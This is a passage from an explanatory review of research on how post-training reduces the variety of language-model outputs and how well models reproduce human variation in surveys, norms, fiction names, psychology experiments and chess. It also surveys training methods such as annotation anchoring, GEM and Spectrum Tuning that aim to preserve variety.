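A model also becomes less varied when it stops making mistakes, and that loss is harmless. Karouzos and colleagues therefore calculated D twice on six tasks where software can check the answers, once for all responses and once for only the correct ones.

On GSM8K, D for all responses fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final Think model, a drop of 0.121. Among correct responses it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop of 0.085, so about 70 per cent of the loss remains when wrong answers are excluded. Since all correct responses to a given problem reach the same number, the models' explanations must have become less varied.

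The researchers estimate that narrowing among correct responses accounts for 83 per cent of the loss of variety in following instructions, 57 to 64 per cent in mathematics, 38 per cent in MBPP (a set of simple programming problems) and under 10 per cent in HumanEval. These shares are rough, and for the final Think model alone, the published distances give about 65 per cent on MBPP rather than 38. The HumanEval estimate also rests on few problems, because the calculation needs at least two correct responses and the base model solved only 23 of the 164 problems at all in 16 attempts.

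Narrowing reduces the benefit of voting, in which software generates several answers and takes the most common one. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy from 56 to 80 per cent, but Think's only from 93.0 to 93.4. Think had little room to improve, so a comparison between equally accurate models is more informative. On algebra problems, Think without its reasoning and an RL-Zero model both got about 49 per cent right. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with seven for Think.

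### Do different models give the same answers?

Consulting several models adds variety only if the models differ from one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue that they differ surprisingly little. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots, such as requests for a motto or a product description, and used 100 of them to test more than 70 models. Each model answered each request 50 times at temperature 1, with the least likely tokens excluded.

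For 79 per cent of the combinations of model and request that the researchers report in detail, the average cosine similarity between a model's responses to the same request was above 0.8. Responses to unrelated requests had a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2. At temperature 2 with min-p sampling, which removes tokens much less likely than the top one, 61.2 per cent of pairs of responses from the same model still had a similarity above 0.8.

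Responses from different models were almost as similar, with average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82 for pairs of models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to describe a range of phone cases. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, although models from the same company are more likely to share training data.

In the paper's best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They plotted the embeddings of the 1,250 responses in two dimensions and saw two groups, a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

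### How strong the evidence is

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute that there are only two groups. They asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time and 11 other topics, 50 times per model and topic. A two-dimensional plot of these responses captured only 25 to 41 per cent of the variation in the embeddings, so it can make separate groups look like one. Three clustering methods applied to the full embeddings each found more than two clusters for every topic.

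They then had a language model read each of the 750 responses about time and label what it compared time to. This avoids using embeddings. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the responses, a sculptor in 18.4 per cent, a pickpocket in 16.4 per cent and a weaver in 13.6 per cent. The figures total more than 100 per cent because some responses used several metaphors. The researchers also labelled 2,150 responses from 43 of the original study's models. A river appeared in 90.2 per cent of these and weaving in only 3.3 per cent.

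The description of two groups was therefore wrong, but the correction doesn't make the models look more varied. Of the 617 responses in the new data that used a single metaphor, 85.1 per cent used a river. The chance that two of them picked at random would both use it is 72 per cent, which makes the effective number of metaphors about 1.4. Schaeffer and colleagues give 1.86, using a formula based on entropy that gives more weight to rare metaphors. Time also had the least variety within models of the 12 topics, which made it a favourable example for showing low variety.

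Their second objection is that two answers to the same request will be more alike than answers to unrelated requests even if their ideas differ, because they share a topic, a language, much of their vocabulary and often a format. The critics looked for pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, both by clustering the embeddings and by having a language model label the ideas.

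| Pairs of responses | Typical similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated requests | 0.11 | under 0.1% |
| Same request, different ideas (labelled) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (clustered) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same request, same model, min-p sampling | – | 61.2% |

A similarity above 0.8 is thus weak evidence that two responses repeat an idea. But pairs from the same model exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some of the measured repetition is real. The stricter comparison may even understate the uniformity that the original study set out to measure, because it uses only responses from models. If all models write in the same style, that style raises the similarity of the comparison pairs too.

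Neither study measured how varied people's answers would be. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that often makes the comparison may be imitating them accurately. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three of the requests but suspected that language models had written most of what they received. They conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish that the hivemind exists, but they don't claim that the idea is false.

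As of October 2026, the paper by Jiang and colleagues is worded more cautiously than the text its critics quote. It describes "two visually prominent regions" in the plot, rather than two primary clusters, and states that the comparison with unrelated requests only indicates the scale. It also presents changes to training as part of the solution, along with changes to sampling. The critics had objected to the claim that only training could help, partly because they measured more diversity when they reworded the request.

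Other weaknesses of embeddings affect both studies and the Olmo 3 results. A few numbers in an embedding can dominate the cosine similarity, and earlier research that the critics cite found that embeddings were worse than people at judging whether texts differ in content. Language models aren't a safe alternative for judging similarity, because they favour text that resembles their own. The Vendi score in the Olmo 3 study uses the same similarities as D, so it can't confirm D independently.

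The Olmo 3 study avoids one of the problems by comparing models on the same prompts, so the shared topic raises similarity at every stage. Format is harder to rule out, because if fine-tuning teaches a model to begin every summary the same way, D will fall even if the summaries still emphasise different things.

### Counting one-word answers

If each answer is a single word, a program can check whether two answers match without using embeddings. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave models 96 requests such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." It covered 44 models in its first runs in July 2026 and 105 by October. Most models answered each request eight times, at a requested temperature of 1.

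Across all the models, 95 per cent of the trees named were "oak", and 95 per cent of the tools were "hammer". In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80 per cent of the total. The median share for the top answer was 58 per cent. When asked simply to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time. Answers from the 87 models by major developers were slightly more concentrated than those from the whole group, so small models aren't responsible for this.

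The one-word limit doesn't seem to cause the effect either. Without the limit, "oak" still led 95 per cent of the time. Names are an exception. When asked for a painter in one word, models mostly answered "Picasso", but with no limit they more often named Vincent van Gogh.

When language models don't give the most common answer to a question, they tend to give the same second answer. When models were asked for a condiment, 91 per cent of the answers other than "ketchup" were "mustard".

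To compare individual models, Parikh scored each answer by how rare it was among the other models' answers:

s(a) = −log₂ [ (times other models gave a + 1) / (number of other models' answers + V) ]

V is the number of different answers seen in the category, and the added 1 keeps the score finite when nobody else gave the answer. Each extra bit means the answer is half as common. Averages ranged from 1.00 bit for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 bits for Phi-4, a lightly trained assistant.

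This score measures how unusual a model's answers are, not how much they vary. Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" all eight times when asked for a cheese. That isn't the usual answer, so Fable adds to the variety across models even though its own answers didn't vary. Phi-4's high score came partly from variation in sampling, and the score dropped by two bits at temperature 0.

Reasoning made answers more conventional. Across 25 models whose reasoning can be switched off, the average score rose from 1.54 bits with the usual settings to 2.10 without reasoning, and 22 of the 25 gave more unusual answers without it. This is further reason to think that reasoning sometimes affects variety, although the census measures a model's agreement with other models, while the Olmo 3 study measures variety within a single model.

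Parikh also tested three open model families with a released version from each training stage. The table gives the average entropy, in bits, of each model's own answers. An entropy of 3 bits corresponds to eight equally common answers, and 1 bit to two.

| Family | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1, 32 billion parameters | 3.19 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
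| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 3.04 | 1.87 | 1.49 | 1.43 |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion | 3.92 | 2.93 | 2.88 | 3.00 |

Fine-tuning caused the largest drop in variety in each model family. Part of this drop comes from learning to answer at all, because a base model may continue the text in some other way. The base models already favoured the usual answers. When Parikh compared the probabilities of about six common answers in each category, the base models gave the overall favourite the highest probability in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, against 17 per cent by chance. Fine-tuning didn't raise that share in the largest Olmo model, but it did increase the favourite's probability.

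The largest Olmo base model never produced "serendipity" in 199 attempts at picking a word. After fine-tuning it became the most common answer, at 14 per cent, and later training stages reduced it to 2 per cent. The word occurs in only 395 of about 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, but in some of these a simulated tool for choosing random words returns it more often than any other word. Parikh doesn't claim that these examples caused the model to favour it.

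Later training can also make a model more varied. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 share a base model, but V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 categories, while V3.2 did so in 7. The census found no general trend towards uniformity in newer models once it compared models of similar size. Successive versions of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen became more conventional, while some recent Claude models became less so.

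### Names in fiction

Exact matching also works for parts of longer texts. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages and recorded the names of 88,919 characters. If name i occurs c_i times among N characters, their measure is

SR = Σ c_i (c_i − 1) / (N (N − 1))

With ordinary prompts, two different characters picked at random had the same name 7.3 per cent of the time on average, as often as if the names were drawn at random from about 14 equally common ones. Elara and Elias were among the most common.

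SR can be split into two parts, one for names the model already overused and one for names that became common only after the prompt changed. Suppose a model calls 60 per cent of its characters Elara and gives every other character a unique name, so that SR is about 0.36. A writer then bans Elara in the prompt, and the model calls half its characters Mira instead. The first part of SR drops to zero, but the second rises to 0.25, which a count of Elaras alone would miss.

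Mozo Quesada and colleagues found this kind of displacement when they gave models lists of banned names. The models began to repeat new names, and the share of their names that appear in civil registries fell by more than half. This resembles the move from ketchup to mustard in the census. Their own method prompts the model for several sets of names and favours those it has used least across all its stories, which reduced the collision probability to 0.4 per cent. They aimed to reduce repetition rather than to match how often names recur in fiction by people. Human authors reuse names too, so the lowest collision probability isn't necessarily the most lifelike.

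### Which findings depend on the measure

Assistants vary less in content than their base models, whether measured by embeddings or by exact matching of one-word answers. Many models also share a favourite answer, and this too can be seen without embeddings, in both the one-word answers and the labelled metaphors.

The size of the loss depends much more on the measure. In the Olmo 3 study, Think lost 62 per cent of the base model's semantic diversity, but on the 12 tasks with a logical measure, the average fell only from 1.03 to 0.93. Removing Think's reasoning can even raise one measure while lowering another. For summaries of Reddit posts, it doubled semantic diversity but reduced the variety of words and phrases from 0.78 to 0.56.

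Researchers also disagree about which stage removes the most variety. Results from the census and the Think line point to fine-tuning. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference training removed it. The Instruct line's results after fine-tuning are closer to Liu's. These findings needn't conflict, because the datasets and measures differ, and a stage can only remove variety that earlier stages have left.

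A comparison with the base model also can't show whether a trained model varies too little. Base models make mistakes and go off topic, which counts as variety on most of these measures. They can also vary less than people do, as Wu and Farnia found for short continuations of text. A model that has lost 60 per cent of its base model's diversity could therefore be more or less diverse than people are.

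## How well trained models reproduce variation among people

To tell whether a trained model's answers vary too little, researchers have to compare them with the answers people gave to the same questions. Surveys work well for this because they record what thousands of people said and who those people were. Researchers need separate tests for coverage, rates and fit to the individual.

### Simulated survey respondents

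In silicon sampling, researchers describe a person to a language model, such as a 45-year-old woman with a degree who lives in a small town, and ask the model to answer a survey question as that person would. They repeat this for many profiles and treat the answers as survey data.

Argyle and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, using GPT-3 and profiles from the American National Election Studies. They found that the relationships between simulated answers resembled those between real ones. Chuyao Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, recounts how the early optimism faded. In 2024, Bisbee and colleagues reported that simulated answers varied too little, changed with the wording of the prompt and produced different regression coefficients from human data. They used ChatGPT, which had been through preference training, whereas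 GPT-3 was a base model.

Too little variation can distort other results. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) cites findings that simulations overestimate the effects of experimental treatments by 2 to 10 times. Part of the overestimate may arise because researchers often divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation of the answers. A simulation with the right difference but a third of the standard deviation would give an effect three times too large.

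### How groups become flatter

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared free-text answers from four models with answers from 3,200 people in the United States. They covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability, and collected about 100 answers from each source for each group. The nine questions included what it is like to be a woman in America, what the respondent thinks about immigration and whether a message is offensive.

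Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. This let the researchers check whether a model playing, for example, a blind person sounded more like blind people or like sighted people imitating them. For the question about what life is like, they used six measures of similarity on each of the four models, giving 24 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When one model was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, its answer began with an expression of regret that it could not see the border. On the annotation tasks, such as judging offensiveness, the effect disappeared, because neither people's identities nor those assigned to the models made much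 difference to the answers.

Wang and colleagues plausibly suggest that this happens because people writing online rarely say who they are, and when a phrase such as "a blind person" does appear, the writer is often not blind. *A Tale of Two Identities* found similar caricatures when it compared 1,512 personas written by three models with people's own responses. The models gave race too much prominence and overused culturally coded language.

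The second problem is flattening, in which a model ignores the differences within a group. Wang and colleagues measured it by counting distinct phrases and answers and calculating the distance between the answers' embeddings. They conclude that all four models flatten groups, and that raising the temperature reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Their explanation for flattening is less convincing. They argue that cross-entropy discourages a range of answers because it rewards a model for producing the likeliest text. But cross-entropy rewards a model for matching the rates at which people give each answer, not for always giving the most common one. The four models were also all assistants, so training on selected responses or preferences could have narrowed their answers. Missing information about who wrote the training text may explain some of the flattening too. If text that mentions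 a group tends to repeat the same few ideas about it, a model that copies this text will produce a narrow range of answers.

### Rates, spread and combinations of answers

A simulation used in place of a survey must also get the rates right. *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models against seven surveys. Four of the surveys follow the same people over time, including Understanding Society in Britain and the China Family Panel Studies, and three question people once, including the General Social Survey.

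Xie and colleagues checked five kinds of pattern in the simulated populations: the distribution of each variable, the association between two variables, predictions from several variables together, the order of events in people's lives, and how that order relates to their characteristics. When the prompts contained only a few facts about each person, the models tended to reduce the population to a handful of types. Xie and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that training on social science data makes the simulated populations more realistic.

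A simulated population can match real people on each question separately but not in how their answers combine. Suppose half of all people support policy X, half support policy Y, and 60 per cent either support both or oppose both. The four possible combinations then have shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent, which gives an effective number of 3.8. A model might also split evenly on each policy but make 95 per cent of its simulated people support both or oppose both. Its result for each policy would be correct, but the effective number of combinations would be only 2.2, because just 5 per cent of the simulated people would support only one policy, compared with 40 per cent of real people.

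*Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions and found an error of this kind. The simulated respondents' opinions were more strongly correlated than real people's, so one opinion predicted the others too well. One of the paper's measures is the share of variation that a single underlying dimension, such as left against right, can account for. In the example with two policies, that share is 60 per cent for people and 95 per cent for the model.

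Models may still learn which groups vary more than others. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) reports that models greatly understate how much well-being varies but largely preserve the differences in variation between socioeconomic groups. A researcher could use such a model to decide which groups to survey, but not to estimate how many people in them are struggling. Suppose a well-being score below 4 indicates serious difficulty. If scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2, about one person in 15 scores below 4. A simulation with the correct mean but a standard deviation of 1 would put only about one person in 740 there.

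### Stating a distribution and sampling from it

A model can produce the wrong rates because it hasn't learned the right ones or because it can't reproduce the ones it has learned. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They first asked GPT-4o to make random choices, repeating each request 200 times at temperature 1.

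| Request | Favourite answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| A whole number from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% |
| A whole number from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% |
| A letter of the alphabet | G | 47% |
| A coin flip | heads | 85% |

When told not to pick 42, the model picked 37 in 52 per cent of its answers. Models from other companies also picked some numbers more often than others, though often different ones.

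They then asked GPT-4o to answer A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time, so the instruction affected only which single answer it gave. In the first case, the model's probabilities favoured A by about 2.5 million to one. Turning those odds into 70 to 30 would require a temperature of about 17, but the software allows at most 2.

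GPT-4o matched the target distribution much more closely when asked for the whole distribution in one call, either as a list of sample answers or as percentages, than when asked for each answer in a separate call. Across five tasks, the average total variation distance (the share of answers that would have to change to match the target) was 0.03 for the single call and 0.52 for separate calls.

This contrast is less impressive than it looks, because the prompt stated the target and the model only had to repeat it when giving percentages. Writing a list is harder, but the model can use its earlier entries to balance later ones. When Jang and colleagues asked for ten lists of 20 numbers between 1 and 5, each number made up exactly a fifth of the 200 entries. Two hundred independent random draws would typically miss an even split by about 0.06, so the model was apparently tracking how often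 it had used each number.

The survey experiment is better evidence, because the prompts didn't contain the answers. The researchers took 100 questions with five-point scales from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. They described 100 people to GPT-4o by race, sex, age, education, income and party, and asked it to answer each question once as each person. The average distance from the real results was 0.46. When they left out the profiles and asked GPT-4o directly how Americans had answered, the distance fell to 0.22. With only 100 draws, even a perfect model would be up to about 0.08 away, which explains little of the gap. Matching the profiles to the actual respondents didn't help.

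GPT-4o answered each of 100 combinations of profile and question 50 times, as a test of how much a single profile's answers varied. It gave the same answer every time for 57 of the combinations, and more than 90 per cent of the time for 80.

A model's answers for the same profile should vary, because many people share the same six characteristics and disagree with one another. Even the much richer profiles that Suchecki and Florès used accounted for only about a fifth of the variance in people's answers. A model that gave the average answer for each profile would therefore reproduce no more than that, however well it predicted the differences between groups.

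Jang and colleagues trace the problem mainly to the training that turns base models into assistants. In three model families, the assistants' average distance from stated targets was 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54, compared with about 0.2 for their base models. One of these families, Mistral, was reportedly fine-tuned without preference training, so preference training can't be the only cause. In OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, the distance rose at every stage of training, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after reinforcement learning.

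The base models received three worked examples and most assistants received none, which could have affected the comparison. The researchers therefore also took two base models and added the weight changes from later training a quarter at a time, keeping the prompt the same. Both models moved further from the target as more of the change was added. More training on ordinary text and code didn't have this effect. A Qwen base model trained on trillions of extra tokens, mostly code, sampled slightly better than the original.

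### How reliable are the stated distributions?

An average distance of 0.22 still means more than a fifth of the answers would have to change to match people's. The models that Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned on survey responses had distances between 0.06 and 0.11, although on different surveys. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models' knowledge of real statistics about economics, health, education and social behaviour, and found it poor overall. Language models may therefore be better at describing a population than at imitating it, but still describe it badly.

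Many questions have no survey results to check models' answers against, but researchers can still test whether different models agree. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine models to state how likely a described traveller would be to choose each of 300 US airports. They repeated each request up to 20 times and ran similar tests with restaurants and consumer products.

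Each model gave fairly consistent answers, and its most probable choices settled after a few repetitions. Answers differed between models, even within a family. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric, always finite relative of KL divergence) between Llama models of different sizes was 0.36 to 0.50. The top five destinations were the same for two sizes in less than 13 per cent of cases. Changing the traveller's description or circumstances produced smaller divergences, between 0.13 and 0.33.

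Such consistency can give false confidence, because a model that repeats the same wrong distribution 20 times looks reliable. The disagreement between models also sets a minimum for the error of at least one of them. The square root of this divergence behaves like an ordinary distance, so if the divergence between two models is 0.36, at least one of them must have a divergence of 0.09 or more from any real population of travellers. Identifying which one requires data on real travellers.

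These results don't contradict those of Jang and colleagues. Asking a model for the distribution avoids the narrowing that occurs when an assistant gives one answer at a time, but the distribution it gives still depends on what that model learned about the population.

### Judging what other people would accept

People disagree about how widely others share a norm. In the 2020 dataset *Social Chemistry 101*, US annotators read rules of thumb about everyday conduct and estimated what share of people would agree with each, choosing one of five ranges from "under 1 per cent" to "over 90 per cent". In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) put the same question to 11 models. They used the 400 rules that were each rated by 50 annotators from a pool of 100.

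The annotators' estimates agreed no better than chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.03 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The models agreed with one another slightly more, with alphas between 0.11 and 0.16 depending on the prompt. This is consistent with the similarity between models that other researchers have found, but the models were far from unanimous.

Galarnyk and colleagues then numbered the five ranges from 0 to 4 and measured how far each model's answer was from the annotators' most common one. The prompt's format made a large difference. For rules taken from confessions on Reddit, the smallest Llama model was 0.77 steps away with a plain question and 2.56 steps when the prompt explained the options. Most models did better when the options appeared in a table.

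The researchers repeated the calculation for separate groups of annotators to find out whose views the models matched. Nine models came closest to people aged 18 to 29 and the other two to people aged 30 to 39. All 11 came closest to people who had never married and had no children. Eight models came closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000 and the other three to those earning under $30,000, so the evidence is less clear for the researchers' conclusion that models also favour the affluent.

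The study shows little about variety within each group, because it reduces each group's answers to the most common one. If 26 of 50 annotators expect wide agreement and 24 expect almost none, a model that matches the 26 gets a perfect score. The researchers acknowledge that this overlooks human label variation. Because agreement among the annotators was at chance level, the most common answer may also be a poor measure of what a group thinks.

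### The right answer for the right person

Wang's cross-national study tested whether models can tell individuals apart. It used 42 questions from the European Social Survey and 685 respondents from each of 30 countries. Two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, received up to 20 facts about each person, including age, education, income and political orientation.

For each question, Chuyao Wang calculated the correlation between countries' simulated and real average answers. With only gender, age and birth year in the profile, the median correlation was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and adding further details did not consistently improve it. The models seem to have applied a single generalisation about each country to everyone who lived there.

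On some questions the models ranked the countries backwards. The prompts gave a numerical scale without saying what each end meant, and on some questions a higher number means less of the thing being measured. The reversal disappeared once the prompt described both ends in words. A wrong ranking therefore doesn't always mean the model lacks knowledge of the countries.

Within countries, the simulated answers were almost unrelated to those of the respondents being simulated, although the samples were large enough to detect a correlation of 0.02 once the results were combined. Individual predictions were no better in countries whose averages the models predicted well. A simple average of neighbouring countries' survey results came closer to the real country averages than any of the simulations. Larger models might do better, but these results show that a model can predict differences between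 countries fairly well while predicting very little about differences between people within them.

*SocioBench* (2025) covers more respondents, with over 480,000 records from more than 30 countries, and reports that models predict individuals' answers with only 30 to 40 per cent accuracy. This accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how many options each question had and how often guessing the most common answer would have been right.

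Language models predict people's answers better when they have better information about each person. Park and colleagues interviewed each participant for about two hours, then gave a language model the transcript and asked it to predict that person's answers. According to Chuyao Wang's summary, simulations based on interviews or survey responses matched participants' answers 82 to 86 per cent as well as participants matched their own answers two weeks later. These simulations also had smaller gaps in accuracy between racial and ideological groups than simulations based on demographics alone.

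In the same data, always guessing the most common answer would reach roughly 75 per cent of human consistency (59.3 out of 79.5) without any information about the person. The simulations close between 30 and 45 per cent of the gap between this baseline and human consistency, a gain that a demographic profile couldn't provide.

### Training on what people do, right or wrong

The interview simulations are meant to predict what a person would say, whether or not it is correct, and some researchers train models for the same purpose. If a tenth of people misread the late colleague's message and reply "Another day, then", the makers of an assistant will want to remove that reply from the data, but a model of human behaviour should send it a tenth of the time.

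*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) introduced Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. The training data came from 160 experiments rewritten as text, with more than 60,000 participants and over 10 million choices. The experiments included gambling, memory and learning tasks in which people make well-known errors. Centaur was trained with ordinary cross-entropy loss to predict whatever each participant chose, whether the choice was good or poor.

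On participants left out of training, Centaur's average loss was 0.44 per choice, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama model and 0.56 for psychologists' specialised models of each task. Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a person made, while the others assigned 56 or 57 per cent. The researchers also ran Centaur without human choices to follow, on a task in which some people plan ahead, others repeat whatever was last rewarded, and many do a bit of both. Its simulated participants showed a similar mixture.

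Critics doubt that this makes Centaur a model of the mind. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, gave it tasks where human limits are well known. It could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people manage about seven, and it could give reaction times of one millisecond. Liu and Ding (2025) removed or changed the instructions for several tasks and found Centaur could still predict the original participants' choices fairly well. This suggests it relied partly on patterns in the participants' earlier choices rather than on understanding the task.

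The critics' results and the original ones are compatible. Predicting a person's next choice from her real earlier choices is easier than simulating her from the beginning, because the real choices keep correcting the model. Training on people's behaviour in 160 experiments also doesn't teach a model to share their limits in situations the experiments didn't cover. The main gain for variety is that Centaur learned people's errors and differing strategies from its training data, which training only on correct choices wouldn't teach.

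Chess shows the difference between correct and human behaviour clearly, because software can judge almost every move. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) describes nine models called Maia, each trained on 12 million online games at one level of skill, from a rating of 1,100 to 1,900. Each model learned to predict the move a player at its level would make, including blunders. Maia matched people's moves about half the time, and each model did best near the level it had trained on. Stockfish, a leading chess program, matched them between a third and two fifths of the time, even when the researchers weakened it, and the mistakes it then made differed from people's.

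Because each model covers one skill level, together they preserve differences in skill that a single model of good chess would lose. Each model still makes the same predictions for everyone at its level, so the researchers later fine-tuned versions of Maia on the games of individual players. These versions predicted a player's moves several percentage points more accurately, and well enough to help identify who had played a set of anonymous games.

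Software that always plays Maia's most likely move drops many of the blunders that Maia has learned, so it plays better than the people in the data, as the low-temperature chess models in *Transcendence* did. To play like those people, the software has to sample moves at the rates that Maia predicts.

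## Training and sampling methods that preserve variety

Researchers have tried to keep more variety in models' output by changing the training data, the loss function, the reward or the prompt. These methods are designed to produce different distributions, so a developer has to decide which one she wants before choosing a method.

She has to specify whose behaviour the model should reproduce, which might be that of a country's adults, the staff of one company or everybody who wrote the training text. She has to specify the situation too, because "Take your time" may be common between friends and rare from a new employee to a manager. She also has to exclude behaviour that the model shouldn't copy, no matter how common it is. The shares of 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent in the late-colleague example reflect all three choices, since they cover only acceptable replies to one kind of message in one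 population.

### Three aims that can conflict

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three aims for a model that serves people who disagree. The model could present the range of reasonable answers in one response, follow a perspective someone has chosen for it, or give each answer as often as a specified population does.

A system can meet one of these aims and fail another. Suppose a user asks whether "Take your time" is a rude reply, and 60 per cent of the relevant population think it is fine. A system that always explains both readings presents the range, but it is useless as a simulated survey respondent, because few respondents answer like that. A system that answers "fine" 60 per cent of the time and "rude" 40 per cent matches the population, but a user who asks once gets only one view. An assistant that always answers "fine" unless the user requests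 a critic's opinion may answer well from any perspective it is asked to take and still fail at the other two aims.

The three abilities that Sorensen and colleagues measure in *Spectrum Tuning* only partly overlap with these aims. Coverage, for instance, counts the valid answers across many separate responses, so a model can score well without presenting two views in the same response.

### Changing what fine-tuning teaches

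Fine-tuning usually teaches a model what to write about as well as how to write it. If 90 per cent of the example replies to colleagues who are running late offer reassurance, the model will learn to offer reassurance 90 per cent of the time, even if the developer only wanted it to be polite. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) uses annotation-anchored training to separate what the model writes about from how it writes.

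Before base training, a language model labels each passage of text with short tags for features such as topic, location and the people involved. The new model learns to write the tags for a passage and then the passage itself. The example responses for fine-tuning also come with tags, but the loss ignores the model's errors in predicting them. Fine-tuning therefore teaches the model how to respond given the tags, and puts no direct pressure on how often it chooses each tag. When somebody uses the model, it writes tags first, and the software removes them from the response. The target is

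P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) · Q(y | x, z), summing over the possible tags z

where x is the prompt and y the response. R is how often the base model would choose each set of tags, and Q is the fine-tuned way of writing a response that fits them. If the base model offers reassurance half the time, the fine-tuned model should too, but with better wording.

The researchers trained small models from scratch and asked them for stories beginning "Once upon a time". A language model labelled eight features of each story, including its location and genre, and the table gives the average entropy of those labels.

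| Parameters | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Annotation-anchored | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

Average accuracy on reasoning and knowledge tests stayed within 1.5 percentage points of ordinary fine-tuning. The main drawback is that developers have to tag the text for base training. When Springer and colleagues used the tags only in fine-tuning, variety stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, so a developer can't add the method to an existing base model. Nobody knows yet whether it works for models hundreds of times larger. The method preserves the variety of topics in the base training text, which may differ from the variety in the stories people would write if asked.

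In the same experiments, more fine-tuning data made ordinary models less varied, whereas more survey data brought the models of Skobelev and colleagues closer to the human level of variety. This is probably because the survey data contained answers from many different people, while the ordinary models' instruction data covered a narrower range of ideas than the base training text.

GEM, a method that Li, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, changes the loss instead of the data. It adds a bonus for entropy to a penalty for departing from the example responses. If p is the distribution of the examples and γ is the weight of the bonus, the best distribution is proportional to

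p(a)^(1/(1 + γ))

This is the same as raising the temperature. With γ = 0.5, the shares of 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent become 42, 30, 19 and 9, and the effective number rises from 2.7 to 3.2. The bonus can counteract overfitting to a small set of examples, but a model that reached this optimum would be more varied than the people in the data.

Spectrum Tuning keeps the ordinary cross-entropy loss but changes the training data. Sorensen and colleagues collected more than 90 tasks in which answers vary, including survey responses, individual people's preferences and random draws from known distributions. Each training sequence contains a task description followed by several answers in random order, and the loss is computed only on the answers. When the model predicts the first answer, it has only the description to use, so it minimises its expected loss by matching the distribution of real answers.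 It can then use each answer to predict the next ones. The researchers left the description out of a fifth of the sequences so that the model also learned to predict from earlier answers alone.

They applied this to base models of 8 to 14 billion parameters from three families and tested them on tasks from sources outside the training data. The table gives averages over the three families. Yield is the number of different valid answers in 100 attempts, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence measures distance from the target rates, most of which came from people's answers.

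| Model | Yield, description only | Yield, description and three examples | Divergence from target rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.8 | 44.2 | 0.083 |
| Usual assistant | 11.7 | 20.7 | 0.228 |
| Spectrum Tuning | 36.7 | 49.2 | 0.069 |

Spectrum Tuning greatly increased yield when a model was given only a description, because base models mostly failed to produce valid answers and assistants mostly repeated themselves. It did much less to bring the rates of different answers closer to their targets. In 21 comparisons with base models, it came closer to the target rates in ten, made no clear difference in ten and did worse in one.

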